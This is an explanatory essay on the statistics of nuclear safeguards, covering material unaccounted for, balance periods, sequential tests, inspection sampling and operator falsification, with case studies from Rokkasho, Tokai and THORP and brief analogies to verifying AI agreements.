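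In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out what the accounts of such a plant could reveal. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, went back over Miller's argument 15 years later. Miller used a formula from the IAEA itself:

smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error of the balance × plutonium throughput

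This is the 3.29σ rule with σ written as a percentage of throughput. Lyman used a relative error of 1 per cent, the IAEA's own standard for reprocessing plants. With one stocktaking a year, he got a detectable loss of 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. A loss of that size would set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. Lyman describes it as the loss above which one could be 95 per cent certain of a diversion, which is not strictly correct.

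The difficulty comes from the size of the plant. Ehinger and Johnson also give the capacities of two older plants under IAEA safeguards, at Karlsruhe in Germany and Tokai in Japan. If all three had a 1 per cent error and one balance a year, their accounts would perform as follows:

| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Plutonium a year | Smallest detectable loss | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
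| Karlsruhe | 30 tonnes | 300 kg | 10 kg | 85% |
| Tokai | 100 tonnes | about 1,000 kg | 33 kg | 20% |
| Rokkasho | 800 tonnes | about 7,500 kg | 246 kg | 6% |

Karlsruhe nearly meets the goal. A plant with a 1 per cent error can meet it only if it handles no more than 243 kg of plutonium in each balance period.

There is some reason to doubt the 1 per cent figure, which the IAEA set in the 1970s from experience at the plants of the time and still had in its glossary in 2022. Lyman takes the unchanged figure as the best indication that measurements had barely improved. That seems too strong, because the figure is a standard that a plant should be able to reach, and it need not change when instruments improve.

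Rokkasho's early results suggest that σ there may be less than 1 per cent of throughput. The plutonium account for 2007 published by CNIC, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, shows 1,880 kg separated and a MUF of less than 3 kg. If σ were 1 per cent of throughput, or about 19 kg, a MUF that close to zero would occur in only about one year in eight. But this is a single result, and the account starts at the separation stage, so it leaves out the earlier chopping and dissolving of the fuel.

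Even with a smaller error, the yearly balance would not be sensitive enough. To detect a loss of 8 kg in 7.5 tonnes on SAGSI's terms, the plant would need a total error of about 0.03 per cent. The IAEA's target for the systematic error in measuring the volume of the main accounting tank at a new large plant is 0.1 per cent. If that systematic error lasted all year and every other measurement were perfect, σ would be 7.5 kg and the smallest detectable loss would be about 25 kg.

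Shorter balance periods help much more. Miller calculated that weekly balances would, in theory, make a sudden loss of 8 kg detectable.

### The case against safeguards at large plants

Miller thought it reasonable to judge safeguards by the detection goals, and safeguards at large plutonium plants did not meet them. For a time the IAEA had also used a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. At Rokkasho that would have been Miller's 246 kg. According to Lyman, the agency had apparently dropped this goal by 1991. He notes that some people saw this as raising standards, but thinks it could equally have been a way to hide how poorly the accounts performed.

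An AI agreement could have the same problem. The smallest amount that inspectors can measure might be larger than the amount that is dangerous, so any threshold would either be too small for them to verify or large enough to permit something dangerous.

Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also lists plants where large gaps stayed open for years. At one of them, a fuel fabrication plant at Tokai, MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Much of it was probably powder stuck inside the glove boxes, but the instrument for measuring it in place had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. That is about 10 kg on 69 kg, more than a significant quantity, so the IAEA could not use these measurements to rule out a diversion even if the powder explained the whole gap. The agency wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made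 the gap public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

By January 2003, the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured a total of 206 kg less plutonium on arrival than reactor operators calculated they had sent. Japan later attributed 147 kg to waste, metal cladding and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these quantities so exactly.

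At the Thorp plant at Sellafield in England, a pipe feeding an accounting tank leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed. The solution that leaked inside the plant contained some 190 kg of plutonium, almost 24 significant quantities. Lyman credits the accountants with the warning in March 2005, when several of the safety instruments were out of order. Staff took another month to confirm the leak.

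Lyman does not allege theft in any of these cases, but they show that finding the material can be harder than detecting a loss statistically. After an alarm, the IAEA or the operator may have to dismantle equipment to find the material, and in the meantime a state would have had ample time to build a weapon.

He also thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms, much as airline passengers have accepted stricter screening since 2001. This would help for a balance with a moderate σ. In the example plant, increasing the false alarm rate from 5 to 10 per cent raises the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg in a month from 57 to 71 per cent. It would do very little for a yearly balance at Rokkasho. The main argument against accepting more false alarms, which Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, later made, is that operators who get too many may start to ignore them or switch the system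 off.

### Whether 8 kg is too much

Other critics think the goal itself is too lax. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, cites the group's estimates of how much weapon-grade plutonium a bomb requires. For a 20-kiloton explosion, about the size of Nagasaki's, the estimates range from 6 kg for a builder with little technical skill to 3 kg for a highly skilled one. A skilled builder would need only 1 kg for a 1-kiloton explosion. The group has proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

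The comparison is imperfect because the IAEA's 8 kg includes losses in manufacture, and the plutonium in a civilian reprocessing plant is usually not weapon-grade. Those differences probably do not explain a factor of eight. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, which Moore attributes to different assumptions about the adversary.

Lowering the figure would require detecting smaller losses, which is harder. In the example plant, the monthly balance would catch a 4 kg loss 23 per cent of the time and a 1 kg loss 8 per cent of the time. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections. Sigma-MUF in a large plant is nearly proportional to the throughput in each period, so halving it would also require about twice as many balances. Moore writes that any change becomes a political fight among the IAEA's members because the agency is chronically short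 of money. He thinks a state could divert enough for a weapon without exceeding the current figure, and that the agency should acknowledge this gap and keep it under review.

### What the defenders reply

SAGSI presented its figures as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. The agency therefore uses the 8 kg figure to decide how to distribute its effort, and a plant whose accounts cannot reveal a loss of 8 kg has not broken any rule. The IAEA warns in its glossary that when sigma-MUF is large, whether because of poor measurements or a very large throughput, the chance of detecting a diversion hidden in MUF is low.

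This answers the charge that the IAEA is breaking a promise, but not the question of how much plutonium a state could take. The defenders rely on other parts of the safeguards system to address that question. Ehinger and Johnson write that it was "always recognized" that the available measurements could not statistically detect the loss of a significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. The IAEA therefore added measures at Rokkasho that were meant to show that the plant was running as its operator declared.

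Before the plant opened, inspectors checked its construction against the drawings and helped calibrate nearly 100 tanks important to safeguards. They verify the material inside the process about every ten days. More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems track the material through the plant, and inspectors also use seals and about 70 cameras. These measures have the advantage of not depending on σ. Someone who wants 8 kg of plutonium has to draw it from a tank and get it out of the building, and an instrument may register an unexplained transfer that is far too small to stand out in a yearly balance.

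Suppose the other layers had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg from Rokkasho, independently of the accounts. Adding the yearly balance, which has a 6 per cent chance of detecting it, would raise the total to 81 per cent. The balance adds almost nothing to the chance of detecting a small theft, but it limits how much could disappear if the other layers failed, since a loss of several hundred kilograms would almost certainly show.

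Nobody can derive the 80 per cent from a formula, because the chance that a camera or a tank gauge will detect a theft depends on which route the thief takes. Sigma-MUF, by contrast, comes from measurement data that an outsider can check. Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant have too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras or seals to cover. They consider these measures a useful addition to accountancy but not a replacement for it.

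Lyman's objection concerns the conditions under which the Rokkasho system was built. Members of its design team said the most important reason for its success was "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. A state that intended to divert plutonium would have a strong reason to withhold that cooperation.

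## Balance periods and losses spread over time

Miller calculated that weekly balances would reveal a sudden theft of 8 kg of plutonium even at a plant as large as Rokkasho. They would be much less effective at detecting a theft of the same 8 kg a little at a time. Safeguards specialists call the first an abrupt loss and the second a protracted loss. A shorter balance period helps detect both only if the measurement errors are mostly random, and in a large plant they are mostly systematic.

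### Fast and slow thieves

The figures below are again for the plant that handles 600 kg a month, and they assume that its instruments keep the same bias all year. They also include the random error in measuring a 200 kg stock at each stocktaking, which starts to matter when the periods are short.

| Balance closed every | Sigma-MUF | 8 kg taken within one period | 8 kg taken evenly over a year |
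|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 51 kg | 0.16 sigma | 0.16 sigma |
| Month | 4.4 kg | 1.8 sigma | 0.15 sigma |
| Week | 1.3 kg | 6.3 sigma | 0.12 sigma |

A fast theft that is nearly invisible on the yearly balance stands out by more than six standard deviations on the weekly one. More frequent balances don't make a slow theft easier to detect, because going from yearly to monthly balances cuts the measurement error to about a twelfth but also cuts the amount stolen in each period to a twelfth.

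Measurement bias makes the diversion hard to detect. With random error alone, the yearly sigma-MUF would be 3.8 kg, and the yearly balance would detect the diversion about two times in three.

Shorter periods have limited benefit, even against the fast thief. Daily balances would reduce sigma-MUF only to about 0.7 kg, because the two stock measurements contribute 0.6 kg however little material moves between them.

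### False alarms over a year

Every extra balance is another chance to accuse an honest operator. Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972), in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, give the rule for n balances whose errors are independent. If each has a false-alarm probability of α, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)^n

This is close to n × α when α is very small. With α at 5 per cent, an honest plant would have at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years if it closed its balance monthly, and in 93 per cent if it did so weekly.

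A higher threshold can keep the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. For monthly balances, α has to fall to 0.43 per cent, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.63 standard deviations, or from 7.2 to 11.5 kg. The chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg then drops from 57 to 21 per cent. The correction reduces detection much less for weekly balances. Their threshold rises to 3.1 standard deviations, but that is only about 4 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would still set off the alarm more than 99 per cent of the time.

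The formula overstates the chance of a false alarm during the year if the balances share a bias, because false alarms then tend to occur in the same years. With the same bias all year and the original 7.2 kg threshold, the example plant would have at least one false alarm in about 10 per cent of years rather than 46 per cent. In those years it would often have several in a row, which could look like a theft in progress.

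### Near-real-time accountancy

According to Lyman, a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment and resolving anomalies. A plant that did one every week would have no time left for production. In near-real-time accountancy, staff instead measure or estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, and use those figures to close the balance. Burr and colleagues say large plants usually do this every 10 to 30 days.

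Barry Jones of British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran the Sellafield site, thought the method "vastly superior" to conventional accountancy. In *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, he claimed that it detected abrupt losses sooner and with higher probability, and gave much greater control of protracted losses. The claim about protracted losses depends on how one uses the sequence of balances.

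The simplest method is to add up the monthly MUFs. The running total, often called CUMUF, lets small losses accumulate until they are large enough to notice. The stocks in between cancel out, so after twelve months the running total is exactly the yearly MUF. If the example plant recalibrated every month and each calibration had an independent error, a test on the year's total would catch a slow loss of 8 kg 13 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for twelve separate monthly tests with the same yearly false-alarm probability. If the bias lasted all year, a test on the running total would catch the loss 7 per cent of the time, the same as the yearly balance.

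Shoman notes that the running total works best on losses early in the sequence. A loss in November has to stand out against the measurement error of the whole year. He also reports Avenhaus and Jaech's result that the running total is the best possible test against a thief who chooses the pattern hardest to detect. Such a thief takes the most in the periods whose errors have the largest total covariance with the errors of the whole sequence. If the stocks are left out, every month in the example plant is alike, so the thief would take the same amount each month.

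This result caused an argument in the 1980s. Bonner and colleagues recount that some specialists had expected monthly balances to give a higher detection probability than a yearly one, until an analysis showed that "less frequent balance closure is better" against this worst-case thief. According to the same analysis, near-real-time accountancy was still faster and more sensitive against abrupt losses. Other researchers soon proposed running two tests side by side, one for each kind of thief.

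### Making the balances independent

Successive balances are related in two ways. An error in the stock they share pushes one up and the other down, whereas a bias in the receipts or shipments pushes them all in the same direction. The transformation known as SITMUF (standardised independently transformed MUF) removes both effects. The analyst predicts each MUF from all the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and divides what is left by its standard deviation:

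SITMUF = (MUF − predicted MUF) ÷ standard deviation of the prediction error

For a whole sequence of balances, software starts with the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly the errors of each pair of balances vary together. It factorises the matrix into a triangular matrix C times its own transpose, then multiplies the list of MUFs by the inverse of C. If nothing is missing, the results are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The alarm thresholds depend only on the number of balances, so analysts need not recalculate them for each plant.

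In the example plant, again leaving out the stocks, a month's MUF has a variance of 19.2 kg², and the MUFs of two months have a covariance of 18 kg² because they share the bias. The prediction for February is therefore 18/19.2, or 94 per cent, of January's MUF. If January's was 5 kg, the analyst expects 4.7 kg in February, with a standard deviation of 1.5 kg. A February MUF of 9 kg would be about 2 standard deviations from zero on its own, but its SITMUF is 2.8.

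The analyst learns more about the bias with each further month. By December, the standard deviation of the prediction error has fallen to 1.1 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be seven standard deviations instead of 1.8.

A thief who has been taking 0.67 kg a month since January gets no such attention. His thefts raise SITMUF by 0.15 in the first month, 0.03 in the second and even less after that, because the analyst's predictions now include the thefts. Nobody can distinguish a steady loss from a biased scale using the balances alone. A company that diverted a constant 3 per cent of its computing to a secret project would be just as hard to detect if inspectors could not determine its utilisation to within 3 per cent.

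The thief is least likely to be caught if he starts on the day of the calibration. If he waited until July and took his 8 kg over six months, an inspector who compared the average MUF in the two halves of the year would have about a 68 per cent chance of catching him.

### Page's test

Page's test is a running total that discards good news. It starts from a score of zero and updates it after each balance:

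new score = old score + SITMUF − k, or zero if that is negative

An alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. The constant k allows for ordinary noise and is best set to half the size of the shift one wants to detect. Because the score never falls below zero, a few low balances early in the year cannot build up a negative score that hides a later loss.

In this invented run, k is 0.5, which suits detecting a shift of one standard deviation per month. The threshold is 3.5, which keeps the false-alarm probability over twelve months below 5 per cent.

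| Month | SITMUF | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.1 (alarm) |

None of the eight values alone would have set off an alarm, even at the lenient threshold of 1.645. A large k with a low threshold helps the test catch abrupt losses quickly, while a small k with a high threshold suits protracted ones. Analysts can run both versions at once if they raise the thresholds to offset the extra false alarms.

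### A simulation of thirteen tests

Bonner and colleagues compared thirteen such tests on a simulated plant with one input, one output and one stock. The plant received 4 kg of nuclear material a month and closed twelve monthly balances. They simulated each situation 100,000 times and set the thresholds so that a plant with no diversion would have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm per year.

The first version of the plant had a stock of 40 kg, with random and systematic errors of 1 per cent each. The second had a stock of 4 kg, so the biases in receipts and shipments mattered more. The third had systematic errors of 2 per cent. The paper gives the third version's stock as 40 kg, but its printed correlations fit a stock of 4 kg. The table gives detection probabilities for two of the paper's loss patterns, a steady loss of 0.3 sigma-MUF a month (3.6 sigma-MUF over the year) and a single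 loss of 3 sigma-MUF in the sixth month.

| Test | Steady: 40 kg stock | Steady: 4 kg stock | Steady: 2% bias | Sudden: 40 kg stock | Sudden: 4 kg stock | Sudden: 2% bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each MUF separately | 7% | 7% | 7% | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Running total | 26% | 7% | 6% | 64% | 5% | 5% |
| Each SITMUF separately | 20% | 6% | 5% | 89% | 76% | 98% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | 71% | 9% | 7% | 99% | 63% | 93% |
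| Two Page's tests on SITMUF | 74% | 10% | 7% | 98% | 76% | 98% |
| Best possible test | 82% | 15% | 11% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The last row is a theoretical upper limit, for an analyst who knew the pattern of the loss in advance. Even that analyst would miss the steady loss 85 per cent of the time in the second plant and 89 per cent in the third, although it was larger in total than the sudden one. Better statistics cannot make the accounts detect such a loss reliably in these plants, which seems to me a fairly decisive answer to Jones's second claim wherever bias dominates.

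Page's test looks very good in the first plant, where much of the error comes from measuring the large stock and cancels from one balance to the next. The comparison slightly favors that plant, though, because sigma-MUF is larger there. The stated error sizes imply a steady loss of about 2.1 kg a year in the first plant and 0.35 kg in the second.

All these figures are for an analyst who knows the size of the errors. Bonner and colleagues also tried a version in which the random error was uncertain by 30 per cent and the systematic error by 50 per cent, which is about the uncertainty they expect from five inspections of ten items each. For a loss of one sigma-MUF a month from the sixth to the ninth month, the detection probability of Page's test on SITMUF stayed between 96 and 100 per cent in 95 per cent of the simulations, while that of the running total ranged from 11 to 92 per cent. This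 result favours Page's test, but it comes only from the first plant, where the test catches nearly every loss of this kind. In the second plant, it catches 18 per cent of them even when the analyst knows the error sizes exactly.

### Tokai, 1988–1996

The best-known gap that grew slowly was at the plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which began operating in October 1988. Its designers expected about 1.5 kg of plutonium to stick inside each of its 17 glove boxes, the sealed chambers where technicians handle the powder, or about 25 kg in all. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, engineers and IAEA inspectors noticed the build-up soon after the plant started. An inspection in 1990 put it at about 20 kg, still within the design estimate. By May 1994 it had reached about 70 kg, and Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted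 for?* (1994) reports that 43 kg of this was in just three of the boxes. Staff cleaned the boxes twice a year, but not thoroughly enough to prevent the build-up.

Although the powder was out of sight, the gap in the accounts was obvious. Detecting a MUF that grows by about 1 kg a month for five and a half years takes no sophisticated test. The operator and the IAEA discussed it privately for years. The public learned of it on 9 May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington released a letter calling for the plant to close until the plutonium had been cleaned out. "This plutonium is not 'missing' at all," a Foreign Ministry spokesman replied the next day. Officials admitted that they had not thought the matter suitable to announce.

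Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, doubted that anyone had diverted the material. He worried that other countries could suspect diversion if the IAEA could not establish where the plutonium was. At the time, Japan was pressing North Korea to account for its own plutonium.

A thief who removed 8 kg over the same period would have needed to take only 120 g a month, hidden in a gap that was growing almost nine times as fast for an innocent reason. The usual allowance for innocent causes would have made the theft even harder to detect. Avenhaus and colleagues drew on more than 200 historical MUF values, found that the average was always slightly positive, and attributed this to process losses. They proposed that an inspector who finds a significant MUF should test it again after allowing for the historical average. This is sensible at a plant where nothing has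 been stolen, but if a theft has gone on since the plant opened, the historical average includes the stolen material and the second test makes allowance for it too.

The question was not resolved until the clean-out ended in 1996, eight years after the plant started. Even then, the remaining gap of up to 10 kg could have exceeded a significant quantity.

### THORP, 2004–2005

At THORP, the Sellafield reprocessing plant, the accounts did reveal the leak, but late. Dissolved fuel flowed through a pipe into one of two accounting tanks, where staff weighed and sampled it. They then compared the result with what the reactor operators calculated they had sent. This comparison, the shipper-receiver difference, normally came out within 0.45 per cent either way. The pipe may have started to crack in July 2004, and the leak became much worse on 15 January 2005. Nuclear Engineering International, drawing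 on the operator's own inquiry, gives the results for the three batches of fuel that went through in those months:

| Fuel processed | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July – 3 August 2004 | August 2004, first figure | 0.59% |
| | 13 April 2005, final figure | 3.9% |
| 9 September 2004 – 29 January 2005 | 17 March 2005 | 3% |
| 31 January – 25 February 2005 | 14 April 2005, final figure | 9% |

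The first figure was only slightly outside the normal range and caused little concern. The 3 per cent in March was nearly seven times the normal margin. An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff put it down to an error in a complicated calculation. At a meeting five days later, early figures for the third batch seemed normal, which supported that explanation, and the plant kept running. Only the final figures in April persuaded people that something was wrong. On 15 April someone requested that a camera inspection take priority over production, but the operations managers did not know why and postponed it. The inspection found the liquid on 20 April.

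By then 83,000 litres lay on the floor of the cell. *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study from the British engineering-safety programme Engineering X, puts the plutonium in that liquid at 160 kg, less than Lyman's 190 kg but still 20 significant quantities.

There were other warnings besides the accounts. A sample from the floor drain on 28 August 2004 contained 50 g of uranium per litre, where there should have been none. The computer link to the laboratory was down, so the result arrived by fax, and nobody entered it until after the leak was discovered. Samples in November and February also contained uranium. Operators investigated only two of the more than 100 alarms that the drain gauge raised in eight months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). Staff at all levels believed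 that a modern plant with welded pipes could not lose so much material, so they concluded that the fault was in the paperwork.

This was very slow by the IAEA's timeliness goals for plutonium. The result for the second batch came 189 days after processing began, and it took another 34 days to find the liquid. Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG Thorp* (2006), a review by the consulting engineer John Large, says that staff often completed the accounts well after the fuel had passed through the plant, sometimes months later. Large also blames the safeguards department for failing to get its concerns across to management.

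Lyman is harsher, calling an earlier claim about THORP's accounting a bluff. In 2001 officials from BNFL and Euratom, the European safeguards agency, had written that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at the plant. After the leak, BNFL explained that its accounting system was not designed to track material on that timescale. Lyman adds that Euratom had its own access to process data and ran its own tests, but apparently noticed nothing either.

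I think this counts less against the tests than he suggests. The liquid escaped just before the tank where staff first measured it, so it never entered the downstream accounts. Those accounts could have balanced perfectly every week while the leak continued. Only a comparison with the reactor operators' figures could reveal it, and at THORP that comparison happened once per batch of fuel. One batch took almost five months to process.

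In February 2006 the European Commission formally warned the operator about its accounting at Sellafield, but did not find that any material had been lost or diverted (*Commission Decision of 15 February 2006 pursuant to Article 83*, 2006). That October a court in Carlisle fined the company £500,000 over the leak (*British Nuclear Group court case transcript and sentence*).

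## How inspectors check figures the operator could falsify

All the tests described so far start from MUF, and the operator supplies every figure in it. A state that takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store can record the 8 kg as still there. The books then agree with the declared stock and MUF stays close to zero, so the tests do not detect the removal.

The IAEA has to assume that a facility might alter its own accounts to hide a diversion, a possibility that domestic safeguards leave out. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, treats this as a basic difference between domestic and international safeguards.

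Inspectors make their own measurements and compare them with the operator's. Remeasuring everything would be best, but *Statistics applied to safeguards* (1993), a course text from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that measurements are expensive, slow and disruptive to the plant. Inspectors usually check a random sample. The operator has to hand over a full list of items and their contents before the inspectors choose their sample. Otherwise he could record the true contents of the chosen items and falsify the rest.

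### How many cans to check

Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, and the operator's records list 1 kg of plutonium in each. A diverter has emptied eight of them to get 8 kg. The inspectors pick n cans at random and raise the alarm if any is empty.

The first empty can has a chance of 1 − n/1,000 of being outside the sample. The second has almost the same chance, and so on for all eight. The chance that the inspectors miss every one is therefore about (1 − n/1,000) multiplied by itself eight times. For N items, of which d are false, the miss probability β is

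β = (1 − n/N)^d

Taking the d-th root of both sides and rearranging gives the sample size:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

With a miss probability of 5 per cent and eight empty cans, β^(1/d) is 0.688, and the inspectors have to check 313 cans. They would need to check 251 for a 90 per cent chance of detection, 83 for a 50 per cent chance, and 28 for a 20 per cent chance. The formula works equally well for racks of chips, because nothing in it is specific to plutonium.

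The formula slightly overstates the number of cans to sample. If the first empty can is outside the sample, it takes up one of the unsampled places, so the second is slightly less likely to be outside the sample too. The exact calculation gives 312 cans here. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation never saves more than three samples in any case relevant to safeguards.

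Inspectors have to check more cans in a larger store, whereas an opinion pollster can interview the same number of people in a large country as in a small one. This is because 8 kg is eight cans however big the store is. If the store held 10,000 cans, inspectors would have to check 3,124. They can check fewer items when a diverter has to falsify many. The IAEA's 1982 manual gives the example of a uranium plant with 12,000 items of 20 kg each, where inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. A diverter would have to empty 75 items, so 470 checks are enough.

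These calculations assume that every can holds the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts vary and the diverter empties as few cans as possible. If five of the 1,000 cans held 1.6 kg each, he would need to empty only those five, and a sample of 313 would detect the theft about 85 per cent of the time instead of 95 per cent.

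The operator might also spread the theft over several kinds of material. Inspectors sort a plant's items into groups of similar items, called strata, and sample each group separately. If he takes 4 kg from each of two strata, the chance of missing the theft in each one rises from 5 to about 22 per cent, the square root of 5 per cent. But the chance of missing it in both is 22 per cent of 22 per cent, which is again about 5 per cent. The IAEA's manual shows that the overall chance stays the same however he divides the theft, provided the inspectors use the same β for every stratum. If they sample one stratum less thoroughly, he can take everything from it. In the manual's example, where he hides 60 per cent of the goal amount in this way, raising β from 5 to 50 per cent in a single stratum cuts the chance of detection from 83 to 34 per cent.

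When inspectors find an empty can, the IAEA first asks the state for an explanation, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). It can then request more information, repeat its measurements (sometimes with a process line shut down for a recount), or ask for more access than it normally has.

### Empty cans, short cans and small biases

Inspectors can recognise an empty can with a crude test. The manual's examples include tipping the can to feel whether its weight is roughly right, and holding a portable radiation meter against it. A diverter who knows this will leave most of the material in place.

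How much the operator could remove from each can undetected depends on the instrument. The manual suggests assuming that a quick test will miss any shortfall smaller than four standard deviations, which is 20 per cent of the contents for a meter with a 5 per cent error. By taking just under 200 g from each of 40 cans, the operator could collect 8 kg and still pass every quick test. To catch him, the inspectors need to measure a second sample accurately. This sample needs only 73 cans, because it is more likely to include one of 40 falsified cans than one of eight.

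Inspectors need both samples because the 313 quick tests would pass every short can, and a random sample of 73 cans would include at least one of eight empty cans less than half the time.

Even accurate instruments leave some room for diversion. Burr and colleagues describe a test on single items that raises an alarm when the operator's figure exceeds the inspector's by three standard deviations of their combined measurement error. For the neutron counter in the earlier examples, this threshold is about 34 g for a 1 kg can. A diverter who takes 8 g from every can in the store gets his 8 kg and stays far below the threshold on each can.

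| Falsification | Missing from each can | False cans | What can detect it | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 1 kg | 8 | A quick test | 313 |
| Partial | 200 g | 40 | An accurate measurement | 73 |
| Small bias | 8 g | 1,000 | The average of many accurate measurements | Depends on the systematic error |

### The difference statistic

To look for a small bias, inspectors average the differences between the operator's figures and their own, then scale the average up to the whole stock. The result is the difference statistic, D:

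D = N × average of (operator's figure − inspector's figure)

If the operator's figures for 1,000 cans are too high by an average of 8 g per can, D is 8 kg. The manual cites a proof by Rudolf Avenhaus, who helped write it, that no test is better than D when the operator has falsified every item by the same amount.

The weakness of D is the inspector's own measurement error. If the errors on a single can have a random standard deviation of σR and a systematic one of σS, with both parties' errors included, then

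variance of D = N² × (σR²/n + σS²)

As with MUF, more measurements shrink only the random term. Suppose the inspectors use a neutron counter with a random error of 1 per cent and a systematic error of 0.5 per cent, and the operator uses the more accurate laboratory analysis described earlier. With a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent, D performs as follows:

| Cans measured | Standard deviation of D | Chance of detecting an 8 kg bias |
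|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.0 kg | 38% |
| 73 | 5.2 kg | 45% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 kg | 47% |

Measuring every can in the store is barely better than measuring 73. The IAEA's manual describes the same limit at a plant making mixed uranium-plutonium fuel, where the chance of detecting 8 kg with D stays at about 50 per cent even with very large samples.

If the inspectors had material from 73 of this store's cans analysed in a laboratory as accurate as the operator's, the standard deviation of D would fall to 1.4 kg. They would almost certainly detect the bias, but they would have to open the cans. In a store ten times as large, the standard deviation would be back above 14 kg even with this analysis.

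D is also less reliable when the diverter has falsified only some of the cans. If 40 cans are each short by 200 g, a sample of 73 may contain none of them or six, and this variation raises D's standard deviation from 5.2 to 6.9 kg in this example. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos, warns that detection probabilities can be "far too optimistic" if analysts ignore the extra spread and assume a normal distribution. The IAEA's manual allows for the extra spread by assuming that falsification makes the random variance up to four times as large.

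### MUF minus D

If a diverter removes material but leaves the records honest, the loss shows up only in MUF. If he falsifies the records to cover the whole loss, it shows up in D instead. He can also falsify them to cover only part of the loss, hoping that neither figure will be large enough to trigger an alarm.

The IAEA's manual gives the example of a plant that has an opening stock of 1,000 units, receives 500, ships 800 and should end with 700. Someone takes 100 units. For simplicity, the example assumes that the inspectors check everything and that measurements have no error. In a full balance, D is the sum of the differences (the operator's figure minus the inspectors') for all four terms, with the same signs as in material unaccounted for (MUF), so an overstated closing stock makes D negative.

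| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true closing stock, 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false closing stock, 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Shipments overstated by 20, closing stock by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Opening stock understated by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

MUF minus D is 100 in every row. D measures how far the operator's figures distort MUF, so subtracting it leaves the inspector's own estimate of what is missing. That estimate depends little on how the diverter divides the loss between removal and falsification.

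One test on MUF minus D is also more powerful than separate tests on D and MUF. In another of the manual's examples, a diverter at the mixed-fuel plant hides the removal of 5 kg of plutonium with small falsifications and removes another 1.5 kg without falsifying any figures. The combined test has a 31 per cent chance of detecting this, with a false-alarm probability of 2.5 per cent. Two separate tests at 2.5 per cent each would have at most a 24 per cent chance of detecting it and could cause up to twice as many false alarms.

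If the two parties have no systematic errors in common, the error of the combined figure follows a surprisingly simple rule:

variance of (MUF − D) = variance of D − variance of MUF

Subtracting one noisy figure from another usually makes the result noisier, but here the operator's errors appear in both figures and largely cancel. The inspector's errors remain, along with some error from checking only a sample.

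The combined figure is therefore only about as accurate as the inspectors' instruments, however good the operator's are. At the mixed-fuel plant, where the operator and inspectors do share some sampling errors, the standard deviation is 3.3 kg for MUF and 4.6 kg for MUF minus D. If the inspectors could trust the operator, a test on MUF with a 5 per cent false-alarm probability would detect a loss of 8 kg with a probability of about 79 per cent. Because they can't, they have to use MUF minus D, and the probability drops to about 54 per cent.

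MUF minus D also covers only material that the inspectors had a chance to check. They need to verify receipts and shipments as these happen, because they cannot measure a can after it has left the plant. Like MUF itself, MUF minus D cannot reveal plutonium that a state never declared.

### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on earlier measurements instead of repeating all this work at every visit. Each seal has a unique mark, and nobody should be able to open and reclose it without leaving traces. The cameras take pictures often enough that nobody could remove a can between pictures. If the seals are intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken evidence that what they checked before has not changed.

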